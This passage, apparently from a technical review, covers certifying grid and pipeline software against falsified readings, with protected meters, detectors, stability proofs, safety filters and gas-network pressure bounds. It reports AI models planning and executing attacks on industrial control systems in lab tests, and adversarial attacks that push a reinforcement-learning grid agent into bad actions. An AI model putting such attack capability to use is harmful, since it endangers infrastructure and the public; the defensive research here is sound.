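The guarantee requires $\rho < 1$ and enough unfalsified readings to determine the state. With three meters, $\rho$ is 0.5 if one is false and 2 if two are false, so only the first case meets the bound on $\rho$. On a real grid, $\rho$ depends on which readings are false as well as how many.

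### Containing a false region

An attacker who enters one utility's network may falsify every reading in an area. Nobody can then recover the grid's true state inside that area from the data, but Jin and colleagues prove that the error does not spread beyond it.

Each line has an index in each direction. The unfalsified readings near one end need some share of their maximum influence on the estimate to cancel the worst false readings at the other end, and the index measures that share. If it is below 1 for every line leading out of the falsified area, the estimator never flags an unfalsified reading as false, and its estimates for the rest of the grid are correct after it removes that area. Because the index depends on the line rather than the attack, engineers can compute it once and reuse it for any area.

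The table shows the share of lines whose index is 1 or more in at least one direction, on synthetic grids that imitate the three parts of the US system.

| Synthetic grid | Buses | Lines | Vulnerable lines, basic estimator | Vulnerable lines, with cone constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,000 | 3,206 | 38% | 30% |
| Western | 10,000 | 12,706 | 47% | 40% |
| Eastern | 70,000 | 88,207 | 49% | 41% |

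The proof no longer rules out an error escaping through a vulnerable line, though the error may not do so. Even with the cone constraints, 42 to 49% of buses have a vulnerable line through which errors from a single falsified bus could spread. These results also optimistically assume that every bus has a voltage meter and injection meters, and that every line has flow meters. With cone constraints, the index depends on the state of the grid, and the figures come from one snapshot.

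Adding meters for line flows or voltages strengthened the guarantee, but adding meters for the net power injected at a bus weakened it. An injection reading depends on every line that meets at the bus, so falsified data on one line can disturb the estimates for all of them. With only voltage and flow meters, the Texas grid could be defended almost entirely against falsified readings on scattered lines. So a utility that wants provable resistance to false data may do better by leaving some injection readings out of the estimator.

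The guarantee doesn't cover falsified readings that are consistent with each other within an area. These readings conflict with the others only at the area's edge, and it is impossible to tell from the data which side is false. Jin and colleagues resolve this by assuming that the attacker can't alter some of the sensors inside the area.

### Protected meters

A protected meter is one that an attacker can't alter, for example because it has a sealed enclosure and its own authenticated link to the control centre. Suppose the three ordinary meters again read 121, 119 and 120 when the true value is 100, and a fourth, protected meter is accurate to within 2. It reads between 98 and 102. If the software accepts an estimate only when it lies within 5 of the protected reading $r$, then every accepted estimate satisfies

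$$|\hat{x} - x| \le |\hat{x} - r| + |r - x| \le 5 + 2 = 7$$

The estimate of 120 is at least 18 away from the protected reading, so the software rejects it. Falsified readings can still get past the rule, but they cannot move an accepted estimate beyond 107. This bound holds regardless of how many ordinary meters are false, what the attacker knows or how the attacker chose the numbers.

A stricter rule gives a tighter bound but more false alarms. A tolerance of 5 never rejects an unfalsified estimate with an error of up to 3. A tolerance of 3 lowers the bound to 5, but it can reject an unfalsified estimate with an error of just over 1. When the rule rejects an estimate, the operator can fall back on the protected reading, which is wrong by at most 2. An attacker can force this fallback at will, so the operator must be able to run the grid on the protected reading alone, at least for a while.

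Any certificate for an AI model that takes this estimate as an input must use an uncertainty set that allows for errors of 7, even though every meter is normally accurate to about 2.

A grid needs more than one protected meter. In the three-bus grid, a protected meter on line A–C with an accuracy of 10 MW and a tolerance of 15 MW limits the error in that line's estimated flow to 25 MW. It would have exposed the falsified redispatch, because it would have read at least 540 MW when the estimate was 500 MW. It would not expose a falsification that leaves the flow on A–C unchanged. In the DC model, the state of this grid consists of two independent numbers, so two suitable protected meters are enough to ensure no false state matches all the protected readings. A 300-bus grid needs 299. If a utility can't afford that many, it can protect the lines whose overload would do the most damage and claim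 a bound for those lines only.

If an attacker finds a way into the fourth meter, the bound of 7 no longer holds.

### Smoothing over missing readings

Engineers can also certify the AI model itself against a limited number of false readings. Smoothing with Gaussian noise works poorly here, because the error in a single false reading can exceed any certified radius. A variant called randomised ablation hides readings instead of adding noise to them. The software gives the classifier a small random selection of the readings, repeats this many times, and reports the majority answer.

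A false reading can influence only the votes that use it. Suppose each vote uses a random selection of 50 readings from 1,000, five of which are false. Then 22.7% of possible selections include at least one false reading. If 80% of all selections lead to the answer "secure", an attacker can reduce that share to no less than 57.3%, so the majority stands however extreme the false values are. With 14 false readings, more than half of the selections include at least one, and the guarantee fails even if the vote is unanimous.

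A classifier given only 5% of the readings at a time will probably make more mistakes when there is no attack. Hoque and colleagues measured a similar drawback with Gaussian smoothing on an attack detector. In tests against an adaptive attack, smoothing raised the detector's score from 0.67 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the 0.80 is not certified. Smoothing also raised false alarms to 9.1% of normal cases.

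The grid's redundancy also limits what ablation can achieve. If a secure and an insecure state differ in only ten readings, a classifier that labels both correctly cannot be certified against five false readings at both. Changing five of the ten readings in each state can produce the same set of measurements, which the classifier would have to label both secure and insecure.

### What learned detectors catch

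Many researchers train software on examples to recognise falsified data. The table shows results from two studies published in late 2026. Liu, Wu and Liu generated their falsified data with neural networks trained on past readings, and Hoque and colleagues shifted one bus's angle gradually in a consistent way.

| Detector | Falsified data | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual residual test | Machine-generated, 14 and 118 buses | 1 to 5% | 4 to 5% |
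| Two-sided residual test | Machine-generated, 14 and 118 buses | 89 to 99% | 4% |
| Two-sided residual test, noise correlated or not Gaussian | Machine-generated, 14 buses | 70 to 88% | 4 to 6% |
| Distance from normal operation | Angle shift of 0.05° or more per step, 118 buses | 100% | 1% |
| Distance from normal operation | Angle shift of 0.02° per step, 118 buses | 48% | 1% |

Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that falsified readings generated by neural networks fit a possible state too well. The networks learn the regular patterns in past data but not the meters' random noise, so the median $J$ was 4 to 44 times smaller than normal. The usual test raises an alarm only when $J$ is too large. Their two-sided test also raises one when $J$ is unusually small, with both thresholds set from 1,200 normal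 snapshots. It takes less than a microsecond and needs no examples of attacks, so it looks well worth adding to existing software.

However, it exploits a flaw in three particular generators. Liu, Wu and Liu did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. The test also gives no added protection against the falsifications that Liu, Ning and Reiter described, which leave $J$ unchanged.

Detectors trained on one kind of attack can fail completely on another. Liu, Wu and Liu trained a neural network on falsifications of the 2009 kind. It identified new examples of them almost perfectly but scored zero on the machine-generated data from all three generators, on both grids.

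Test design can also inflate a detector's score. Hoque and colleagues trained and tested one on 1,529 half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements, covering five types of attack and normal operation. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them into training and test data, the detector scored 0.96. Neighbouring windows are nearly identical, so it had in effect already seen many of the test cases. When it was trained only on earlier windows and tested on later ones, its score averaged 0.88 and fell to 0.77 in the worst period.

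On a simulated 14-bus grid, a detector that combined network traffic with residuals caught every crude change to the readings. It flagged 6% of the changes that matched a possible grid state, the same as its false alarm rate on normal data, so it could not distinguish these changes from normal readings.

Looking beyond a single snapshot helps detect falsified measurements. Ordinary operation uses only a small part of all possible states, and the last detector in the table measures how far the estimated state lies from that part. It caught all 50 attacks at each of the faster speeds, which shows with 95% confidence that it catches at least 94% of such attacks. At the slowest speed it missed about half. A detector that looks for sudden changes did worse, catching 14%. The distance test is also known to miss falsified states that resemble ordinary operation.

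Tests of other recent designs have also shown improvements. Li, Xiao and colleagues found that their detector recognised small coordinated changes better than four other learned detectors on grids of 14 to 118 buses. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) replaced the estimator itself with a neural network trained on clean data and the power flow equations. On a 118-bus grid with falsified readings, its average error was 55% lower than that of an otherwise similar network that gave those equations a fixed weight.

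A certificate against falsification would guarantee that, for every change in a given set, either the alarm sounds or the estimate stays within a given error. The protected meter's bound of 7 has this form. A detection rate of 99% covers only the attacks in a test set, and a real attacker can choose the kind that the detector missed. No detector can identify falsified readings from a single snapshot if they match an ordinary state with ordinary noise.

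Detectors are still useful because they make an attack harder and may give early warning, but their false alarms are a practical obstacle. If the software estimates the grid's state every five minutes, a 4% false-alarm rate means about 12 false alarms a day.

### How many readings an attacker could reach

Guarantees that assume a limited number of false readings depend on how much of the network an attacker can take over, and AI may be making takeovers easier. Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that three of the ten produced a working plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos considered frontier models succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9% of attempts. The best American model with downloadable weights succeeded in 5.2%, and the best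 foreign one in 36.2%.

The study included 2,520 attempts at complete plans, so chance does not explain these differences. But Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results and has not named the models, which makes its figures hard for others to check. The models also received information about their targets and only had to plan, so the tests did not measure whether they could carry out an attack, let alone falsify a consistent set of readings.

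Two other sets of tests went beyond planning. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes experiments by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, and in one case got from the edge of the network to the industrial control systems in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen also sells security services, but results from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does not, support the same conclusion. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, on simulated attacks that include a seven-step intrusion into an industrial control system. Performance kept rising with more computing power and showed no sign of levelling off.

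These tests concern access, but a consistent falsification also requires knowledge of how the readings fit together. Xiao and Weng argue that past measurements can supply much of that knowledge. It would be unwise for a certificate to assume that attackers lack either access or knowledge.

Attackers also rarely gain access to just one meter. All the readings from a substation usually pass through the same remote terminal unit, and many substations may share one communication link. Liu, Wu and Liu assume an attacker between the substations and the control centre who can replace everything that passes through. A limit of five false readings therefore offers little assurance if one compromised link carries 200 readings. The limit should count compromised links or substations instead, and a protected meter should not share a link with the meters it checks.

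## Controllers that act repeatedly, and recovery after a disturbance

An AI controller keeps acting on the grid, and each action changes the readings that determine its next one. A certificate for a single output therefore doesn't show what state the grid will be in a hundred steps later. For example, in *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids*, Kamal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers to copy an optimiser that uses wind turbines to support the frequency of a small grid. One controller, a simple linear formula, held the first dip in frequency to the required limit, as the optimiser did, but the frequency then began to diverge.

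A late reading can do similar damage. Suppose a controller cancels the whole measured deviation at every step. It removes a deviation of 0.5 in one step if the reading is current. If the reading is one step old, the controller cancels the same deviation twice, and the true deviation cycles through 0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5 and 0 forever.

### A voltage that recovers from a shock

Let $x$ be the deviation, in kV, of a 12.47 kV distribution line from its rated voltage. At every step, a controller removes 20% of the deviation it measures. The meter may be wrong by up to 0.05 kV ($e$), and changes in load may move the voltage by up to 0.01 kV ($w$):

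$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.2\,(x_t + e_t) + w_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |x_{t+1}| \le 0.8\,|x_t| + 0.02$$

If the deviation is at most 0.1 kV now, it will be at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.1 kV at the next step, and at every step after that. A larger deviation shrinks towards this range. The limit of 0.1 kV is five times what the errors can add in one step. For a controller that removes a share $k$ of the reading, the limit is the meter error plus the disturbance divided by $k$. A slower controller that removes 5% per step would have a limit of 0.25 kV with the same meter.

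Now suppose a fault leaves the voltage 0.5 kV off. After $t$ steps,

$$|x_t| \le 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.8^t$$

which is 0.154 after nine steps and 0.143 after ten. The voltage is therefore within 0.15 kV in at most ten steps, whatever the errors do within their limits. This is a certificate of resilience, because it names a shock, an acceptable level and a time. A target of 0.11 kV takes up to 17 steps, and a target of exactly 0.1 has no guaranteed time at all. The certificate also assumes that no second shock arrives. Another 0.5 kV at step ten could push the deviation to 0.64 kV, just over a 5% voltage limit of 0.62 kV.

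If someone falsifies the reading by up to 0.5 kV, the errors can add 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.11 kV per step, and the limit rises to 0.55 kV. The controller moves the voltage until the false reading is close to zero, which leaves the true voltage wrong by about the size of the falsification. Retuning the controller hardly helps. The guarantee needs a cap on the falsification, which a protected meter can supply.

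### Reachable sets, invariant sets, Lyapunov functions and barriers

For a general controller $\pi$ and grid model $f$, the next state is $x^+ = f(x, \pi(x + e), w)$. The reachable set contains every state the system could be in after a given number of steps:

$$R_{t+1} = \{\, f(x, \pi(x+e), w) : x \in R_t,\ e \in E,\ w \in W \,\}$$

where $E$ and $W$ contain the allowed measurement errors and disturbances. In the example, a voltage that starts exactly 0.5 kV too high is between 0.38 and 0.42 kV too high after one step. After ten steps it is somewhere between 0.04 kV too low and 0.14 kV too high. Reachable sets give precise answers, but only for the steps that someone has computed.

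An invariant set $S$ covers unlimited time. Once the state is inside, no allowed error can push it out:

$$x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, \pi(x+e), w) \in S \quad \text{for every } e \in E,\ w \in W$$

The range from −0.1 to 0.1 kV is invariant in the example.

A Lyapunov function $V$ works like a measure of stored energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls by at least a fixed share $\kappa$ at each step:

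$$V(x^+) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x)$$

With exact readings and no disturbance, $V = |x|$ meets this condition with $\kappa = 0.2$, so the deviation dies out completely. With errors it can't. Li and colleagues therefore add a term $\psi(w)$ for what the disturbance can contribute in one step:

$$V(x^+) \le (1 - \kappa)\,V(x) + \psi(w), \qquad \psi(w) \le v$$

Every set of states with $V \le \rho$ is then invariant if $\rho$ is at least $v/\kappa$ and the condition holds throughout the set. In the example, $v/\kappa$ is 0.02/0.2, or 0.1 kV again.

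A barrier certificate $B$ separates the states that the system can reach from the unsafe ones. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, use three conditions:

$$B(x) > 0 \text{ if } x \text{ is unsafe}, \qquad B(x) \le 0 \text{ if } x \text{ is a starting state}, \qquad \dot B(x) < 0 \text{ wherever } B(x) = 0$$

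The last condition means that the system always moves back towards the safe side when it touches the boundary. This suits a system that moves continuously, but a controller that acts in steps could take the system across the boundary all at once, so the proof has to cover every state with $B \le 0$. With $B = |x| - 0.6$, for example, any voltage within 0.6 kV of its rating is within 0.5 kV one step later. A barrier certificate shows that the voltage never becomes unsafe, but not that it recovers.

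### Proving the conditions for a neural controller

Real equipment can only do so much at once. A network with two ReLU units can represent a controller that removes 20% of the reading $z$ but never more than 0.06 kV per step:

$$u = \max(0.2z + 0.06,\ 0) - \max(0.2z - 0.06,\ 0) - 0.06$$

With this controller, the Lyapunov condition with $\kappa = 0.2$ holds for every deviation up to 0.35 kV but fails for large ones. For example, a deviation of 0.6 kV may shrink only to 0.55 kV, while the condition requires it to shrink to 0.50 kV.

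That is enough for a proof, but verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check boxes, and with several state variables the set $V \le \rho$ usually has curved sides. Li and colleagues solve this by choosing a box $\mathcal{B}$ around the set and checking, for every state in the box and every allowed disturbance, that

$$\big[\,V(x^+) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) + \psi(w) \ \text{ and } \ x^+ \in \mathcal{B}\,\big] \quad \text{or} \quad V(x) > \rho$$

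States outside the set pass automatically because they satisfy the second alternative. Bound propagation settles the easy parts of the box, and the verifier splits the rest into smaller parts. The method allows any bounded disturbance, so an engineer can include measurement error as one more component of $w$.

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.35, and a reachable-set calculation covers larger deviations. After the 0.5 kV shock, the worst-case deviations in the first three steps are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 kV. The Lyapunov condition then guarantees a deviation below 0.15 kV after eight more steps. The limited controller therefore needs up to eleven steps, compared with ten for the unlimited one.

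For continuous-time systems, the proof requires the gradient of $V$, which α,β-CROWN obtains by adding the gradient calculation to the formula it checks. The proof must also show that the system moves inwards wherever the set touches the edge of the box. When $V$ is a neural network, engineers usually leave out a small region around the target, where the conditions are hard to meet exactly. The proof then shows that the system reaches this region, not the target itself.

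Certification also requires finding a suitable $V$. A common method trains the controller and $V$ together, uses a verifier to search for counterexamples, adds any it finds to the training data and repeats. Li and colleagues instead train directly on the verifier's worst-case bound. For a simulated drone, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues train a neural network to serve as the certificate, not the controller, and need no separate verification step. Their training score uses guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states, and it can reach zero only if all three barrier conditions hold. On 13 test systems with 2 to 9 state variables, training succeeded from all ten random starting points, with average times of 0.5 to 19 seconds. The system that took longest had only two variables, while the one with nine took 1.1 seconds, so at this scale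 training time depends more on the shape of the equations than on their number.

Reachable sets for neural controllers take much longer to compute. Each step's set is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates from step to step, so the set may eventually overlap an unsafe region that the real system never enters. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the sequence of steps by computing both the states the system can reach from its starting states and the states that could lead to an unsafe one a few steps later. If the two sets don't overlap, the system is safe.

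For a simulated car with four state variables and the largest of three controllers, this cut the time for a safety proof over 50 steps from 2,928 seconds to 409. For an aircraft with six variables, a safety proof over only ten steps took about an hour, compared with up to two hours for the forward calculation alone. However, the forward calculation also proves that the aircraft reaches its goal. Proving both properties from both ends took three to four hours, so the forward calculation alone is still faster when both are needed.

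### Voltage and frequency controllers that are stable by design

Researchers in energy systems often avoid this search by restricting the controller so that stability follows from its structure. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure*, do this for solar plants that hold voltages steady by adjusting their reactive power $q$:

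$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \varepsilon\,(\phi(v_t) - q_t)$$

Here $v$ contains the measured voltages, $\phi$ is the neural network's target for reactive power, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the way the plants move towards it at each step. Injecting reactive power raises the voltage, so the targets should fall when voltages rise. The proof requires this of all the plants together. For any two voltage patterns $v$ and $v'$,

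$$(\phi(v) - \phi(v'))^\top (v - v') \le 0$$

One plant may break the pattern if others compensate, which lets the plants make better use of their neighbours' readings. The network meets the condition automatically because it represents a bowl-shaped function of the voltages, and $\phi$ is the downhill slope of that function. The steps must also be small enough:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{2}{1 + L^2 \|X\|^2}$$

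where $L$ is the network's steepest response and $\|X\|$ measures how strongly reactive power moves the voltages. If their product is 3, the plants may move at most a fifth of the way per step.

The voltages are guaranteed to settle, but not necessarily within their limits. This guarantee holds fully only for a linear approximation of power flow. With the real equations, it holds when the system is close enough to its final state, and nobody has yet worked out how close that must be. The analysis also leaves out the fact that the trained controllers clip their targets to what each plant can deliver. Yuan and colleagues prove that measurement noise and delays degrade the result gradually rather than abruptly, but they don't give a number like the 0.1 kV in the example, and an operator would need one.

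Kamal and colleagues build stability into a neural frequency controller that briefly draws extra power from a wind turbine's spinning rotor when demand jumps. A ReLU unit's output always lies between zero and its input, and other common units have similar ranges. The stability proof lets each unit output any value in its range, and one matrix inequality then shows that a Lyapunov function $V = x^\top P x$ falls at every step. Training alternates between copying the optimiser and restoring this inequality.

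In a detailed simulation of a 33-node grid with two diesel generators and three wind turbines, a sudden shortfall of 0.75 MW lowered the frequency to about 59.35 Hz without the controller, but only to about 59.5 Hz, the chosen limit, with it. But the proof covers only stability, and only in a simpler model with four state variables. The controller learned the frequency limit by imitation, and in some runs of the simpler model the frequency fell slightly below it. The software also sets very small control signals to zero, which the proof doesn't cover. Kamal and colleagues point out that a brief dip would not normally trip the relays that disconnect customers, and that a stricter limit could absorb the imitation errors. That is sensible, but they don't compute how large those errors can be, so the necessary margin is a guess.

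*Model-Free Power System Stability Enhancement with Dissipativity-Based Neural Control* (2025) trains one central controller for all of a grid's inverters that imitate conventional generators. This design depends even more heavily on good data, because the controller needs the frequency and voltage angle of every one of these inverters, and a false reading from one can affect the commands to all the others.

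| Work | System | Size | Measurement errors in the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Code examples | 1 or 2 state variables | Possible, as a bounded disturbance |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | 13 test systems | 2 to 9 state variables | None, and no disturbances |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cart, car and aircraft | Up to 6 state variables | None, but disturbances allowed |
| Yuan and colleagues | Campus grid | 49 buses, 13 controllers | None in the main theorem; an effect without a number in a second result |
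| Kamal and colleagues | Diesel and wind microgrid | 4 state variables | None |

Real grids are far larger. The 500-bus South Carolina model that Su and Zhao used has 51 conventional generators. Even the simplest model gives each generator an angle and a speed, which makes 102 state variables before counting any governors, inverters or controllers. Splitting each variable's range in half once produces 512 boxes for nine variables and about 5 × 10³⁰ for 102. Verifiers don't have to split every variable, but proofs that search the state space currently suit a single plant or a heavily simplified grid. Stability by design can cover more equipment because it doesn't require this search, but it needs stronger assumptions about the physics.

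### Filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter sits between the AI and the equipment and changes an action only when it would be unsafe. The AI itself can then be of any kind, including one that is too large to verify. One type of filter uses a function $h$ that is positive or zero in safe states, and picks the action closest to the AI's proposal for which

$$h(x^+) \ge (1 - \alpha)\,h(x), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

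Each step may therefore use up at most a share $\alpha$ of the remaining safety margin. Suppose the voltage is 0.52 kV above its rating, the limit is 0.62 kV above it, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The margin is 0.10 kV, so the voltage may rise by at most 0.05 kV in this step. Load changes may add 0.01 kV, which leaves 0.04 kV for the AI's action. If the AI chooses an increase in solar exports that would raise the voltage by 0.08 kV, the filter limits that rise to 0.04 kV.

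This calculation assumes the meter is exact. If the meter may read 0.05 kV too low, the true margin may be only 0.05 kV, and the largest safe rise is 0.015 kV. A filter that did not account for this error would allow more than twice that rise.

A filter also needs an acceptable action in every safe state. A function $h$ that ensures this is called a control barrier function. Li and colleagues show how to verify one when an action's effect is proportional to its size. The best action then lies at a corner of the allowed range, so the verifier only has to compare the corners for each region of states.

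Simpler filters look just one step ahead. The one in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) simulates each action that a learned agent proposes and rejects it if any line would exceed its rating. The agent learns nothing about safety limits, so engineers can retrain it without changing the filter. But an action that is safe now can leave no safe action later. If a line is overloaded by 10 MW for three hours and a 20 MWh battery relieves it, the filter will approve the discharge in the first two hours. In the third, the battery is empty and there may be no acceptable action. A control barrier function would have to treat the stored energy as part of the state.

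*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) reports that grid operators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia are considering such safeguards for connecting renewable plants. It also warns that it is poorly understood how much filters would restrict the services those plants provide, such as frequency support. The voltage example suggests that the restriction could be substantial where meters are poor.

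### Measuring how a congestion agent degrades and recovers

For agents that relieve overloaded lines by switching equipment, researchers have so far mostly measured robustness. The EU's AI Act requires robustness of high-risk systems without saying how to quantify it. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose a method and apply it to an existing reinforcement-learning agent on a simulated 14-bus grid. They averaged the results over 35 runs of up to 8,064 five-minute steps, or four weeks. Their software alters the readings that the agent receives but leaves the grid itself unchanged, in three ways:

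- Random faults set a reading to zero or multiply it by a random factor, for half an hour on average. The chance of a new fault at each step ranges from 20 to 100%.
- A gradient attack changes readings by up to 10% at every step to make the agent's preferred action look worse.
- A learned attack uses reinforcement learning to choose when to strike and how. It can push the agent towards a particular action with changes of up to 10%, or replace up to three readings with zero or a huge number.

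The robustness metrics compare the agent's behaviour with and without the altered readings. They include the total reward (the simulator's score for running the grid well), the time until the grid fails, the reward earned per action, and how often and how much the agent's actions change. The resilience metrics measure how long each decline in the reward or the state of the grid lasts, how deep it is, and how long recovery takes.

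Under the gradient attack and most levels of random faults, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and running time. The learned attack cut both to less than 30%.

| Metric | Random faults, 20% | Random faults, 100% | Gradient attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of the changed actions to the originals | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
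| Steps for the grid's state to recover | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |
| Declines in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The attacks did not have the same options, because only the learned attack could deliberately insert zeros and huge numbers. A control room's bad-data check would probably catch many of those values.

The recovery times also need careful interpretation, because Tjhay and colleagues measure from the lowest point of a decline to the highest point that follows. An agent that returns to acceptable operation quickly but peaks much later therefore appears slow. The learned attack did by far the most damage but produced the fewest declines, probably because a run ends when the grid fails, which leaves no time for further declines.

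These metrics help compare agents and find weak points, such as the load reading at one substation that the gradient attack exposed. Like other attack-based tests, they don't certify that an agent is robust. The agent looked robust until it faced the learned attack, and a better attack might do even more harm.

Tjhay and colleagues leave the question of which scores are safe enough for certification to future work. A proof would also have to cover every allowed combination of false readings over thousands of steps. Analyzing only ten steps for the aircraft with six state variables took about an hour, even with exact readings.

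## Pressure limits and leak detection in pipelines under measurement error

Proofs about controllers take a long time mainly because a verifier has to search a huge number of possible states. Gas pipelines need much less searching because their pressures respond to errors in a predictable direction. When customers take more gas, no pressure in the network rises, so two calculations, one at the highest demand and one at the lowest, can often certify a whole uncertainty set.

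### Pressure along a single pipe

As friction lowers the pressure, the gas expands and moves faster, so it loses pressure more quickly towards the end of the pipe. For a steady flow $q$, the squared pressure falls in proportion to the squared flow:

$$p_{\text{out}}^2 = p_{\text{in}}^2 - K q^2$$

The coefficient $K$ depends on the gas and on the pipe's length, diameter and roughness. In *Monotonicity of Dissipative Flow Networks Renders Robust Maximum Profit Problem Tractable*, Vuffray, Misra and Chertkov (2015) derive the relation from the full gas flow equations by ignoring changes over time, which they consider acceptable for planning a day's flows.

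Suppose the inlet is at 60 bar, the flow is 100 thousand cubic metres an hour and $K$ is 0.1, which is roughly right for a 100 km pipe with an inner diameter of 40 cm. The outlet is then at 51.0 bar. If the pressure reading may be wrong by 1% and the flow reading by 5%, the worst case combines the lowest inlet pressure with the highest flow:

$$\sqrt{59.4^2 - 0.1 \times 105^2} = 49.25 \text{ bar}$$

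Lowering the inlet pressure or raising the flow always lowers the outlet pressure, so no other combination in the box gives a lower outlet pressure. If the customer's contract requires 49 bar, this single calculation is enough to certify that every combination in the box meets the requirement.

The certificate also depends on $K$. Aßmann, Liers and colleagues (2018), in *Deciding Robust Feasibility and Infeasibility Using a Set Containment Approach*, point out that a pipe's roughness changes as the pipe ages and collects dirt, and is hard to measure once the pipe is in service. If $K$ may be 10% higher than assumed, the outlet pressure could be as low as 48.1 bar, which breaks the contract.

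Measurement errors affect the calculated outlet pressure more when a pipe is close to its capacity. At a flow of 180, the calculated outlet pressure is 19 bar. With the same percentage errors, the worst case has no solution, because an inlet pressure of 59.4 bar cannot push a flow of 189 through the pipe.

### Two calculations for a whole network

Vuffray and colleagues prove that the same property, called monotonicity, holds across a network. Suppose some customers take more gas while the supply point stays at the same pressure. Then, for any point in the network, there is a path from the supply point along which no pipe carries less gas than before. Each pipe on that path loses at least as much pressure as before, so the pressure at that point cannot have risen.

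If 20 customers can each take any amount between a minimum and a maximum, the box of possible withdrawals has about a million corners, but only two need to be checked. Pressures are lowest everywhere when all 20 customers take their maximum, and highest when all take their minimum. If the first case meets every lower pressure limit and the second meets every upper one, every combination of withdrawals in between meets both.

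### Loops, compressors and valves

Pressure is monotonic in the withdrawals even if the network contains loops. Uncertain friction is harder to handle, because higher friction on one side of a loop pushes gas to the other side.

For example, suppose gas travels from a 60 bar inlet to a customer taking 100 units along two routes, each made of two pipes in series. Every pipe's $K$ may be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. With all four at 0.4, the pressure halfway along the first route is 51.0 bar. If the second pipe on that route has a $K$ of 0.2 instead, the pressure drops to 49.5 bar because more gas flows along that route. An engineer who checked only the case with the highest friction everywhere would miss this lower pressure.

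Aßmann and colleagues show that in a network without loops, where the customers' demand fixes the flow in every pipe, a linear program can determine exactly whether the pressure limits always hold. For networks with loops, they use polynomial optimisation, with one method to prove that the limits always hold and another to prove that they can fail. Both methods rely on approximations, so some cases stay undecided. On a four-node loop, they let each pipe's coefficient lie anywhere between 1 and some upper value. They proved that the limits always hold for upper values up to 2.5 and can fail from 3.2, but could not decide the cases in between. On a seven-node loop, the most precise version of the first method took more than 13 minutes for each of the 42 pressure conditions.

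In a network with compressors, the operator also has to choose their settings before knowing the exact demand. Aßmann, Liers and Stingl (2018), in *Decomposable Robust Two-Stage Optimization*, compute the cheapest settings that work for every case in an uncertainty set. In the hardest version, demands may be 20% above or below forecast, and friction coefficients may be up to twice their nominal values.

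On a 40-node network, the most precise calculation took 49 minutes. A coarser one took 42 seconds and gave settings that cost 1.3% more, and the coarsest took under 4 seconds but gave settings that cost 76% more. A coarser calculation overestimates the worst case, so its settings use more fuel but are still safe within the model.

The model leaves out a lot. Its compressors raise the squared pressure by a chosen amount regardless of the flow, and none of them can be part of a loop. On the 40-node network, the researchers therefore replaced the one compressor in a loop, along with the control valves, with pipes that lose no pressure. *Exact methods for two-stage robust optimization with applications in gas networks* (Aßmann, 2019) applies the approach to a realistic model of the Greek network. *Robust Gas Network Operation via an Outer Approximation Framework* (Bernhard, Kuchlbauer and colleagues,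 2024) presents a method that can include whole-number decisions, which are needed to represent open or closed valves.

Monotonicity can also fail if the equipment reacts to demand. Suppose the operator starts a second compressor whenever the flow exceeds 103. The lowest outlet pressure then occurs just below 103 rather than at 105, so checking the two extreme cases no longer covers the ones between them.

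### Pressures that change during the day

*Monotonicity Properties of Physical Network Flows and Application to Robust Optimal Allocation* (Misra, Vuffray and Zlotnik, 2020) extends the proof to flows that vary over time. An engineer simulates the network twice with the same compressor schedule, once with the highest withdrawals at every moment and once with the lowest. If the readings leave the initial pressures uncertain, the first simulation has to start from the lowest possible values and the second from the highest.

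The proof leaves out the gas's inertia, so it applies only to slow changes. Misra and colleagues simulated a 20 km pipe and found that monotonicity held when the outlet flow rose and fell three times in 24 hours, but failed when the flow did so three times in one hour.

The researchers also simulated a working pipeline system with 715 km of pipe and four compressors, using flows from its SCADA records. Raising every withdrawal by 5% lowered the pressures almost everywhere. They attribute a few small exceptions to inertia and numerical precision. These are unlikely to matter in practice, but a strict certificate would need a margin to cover them, and the theorem doesn't give the size of that margin.

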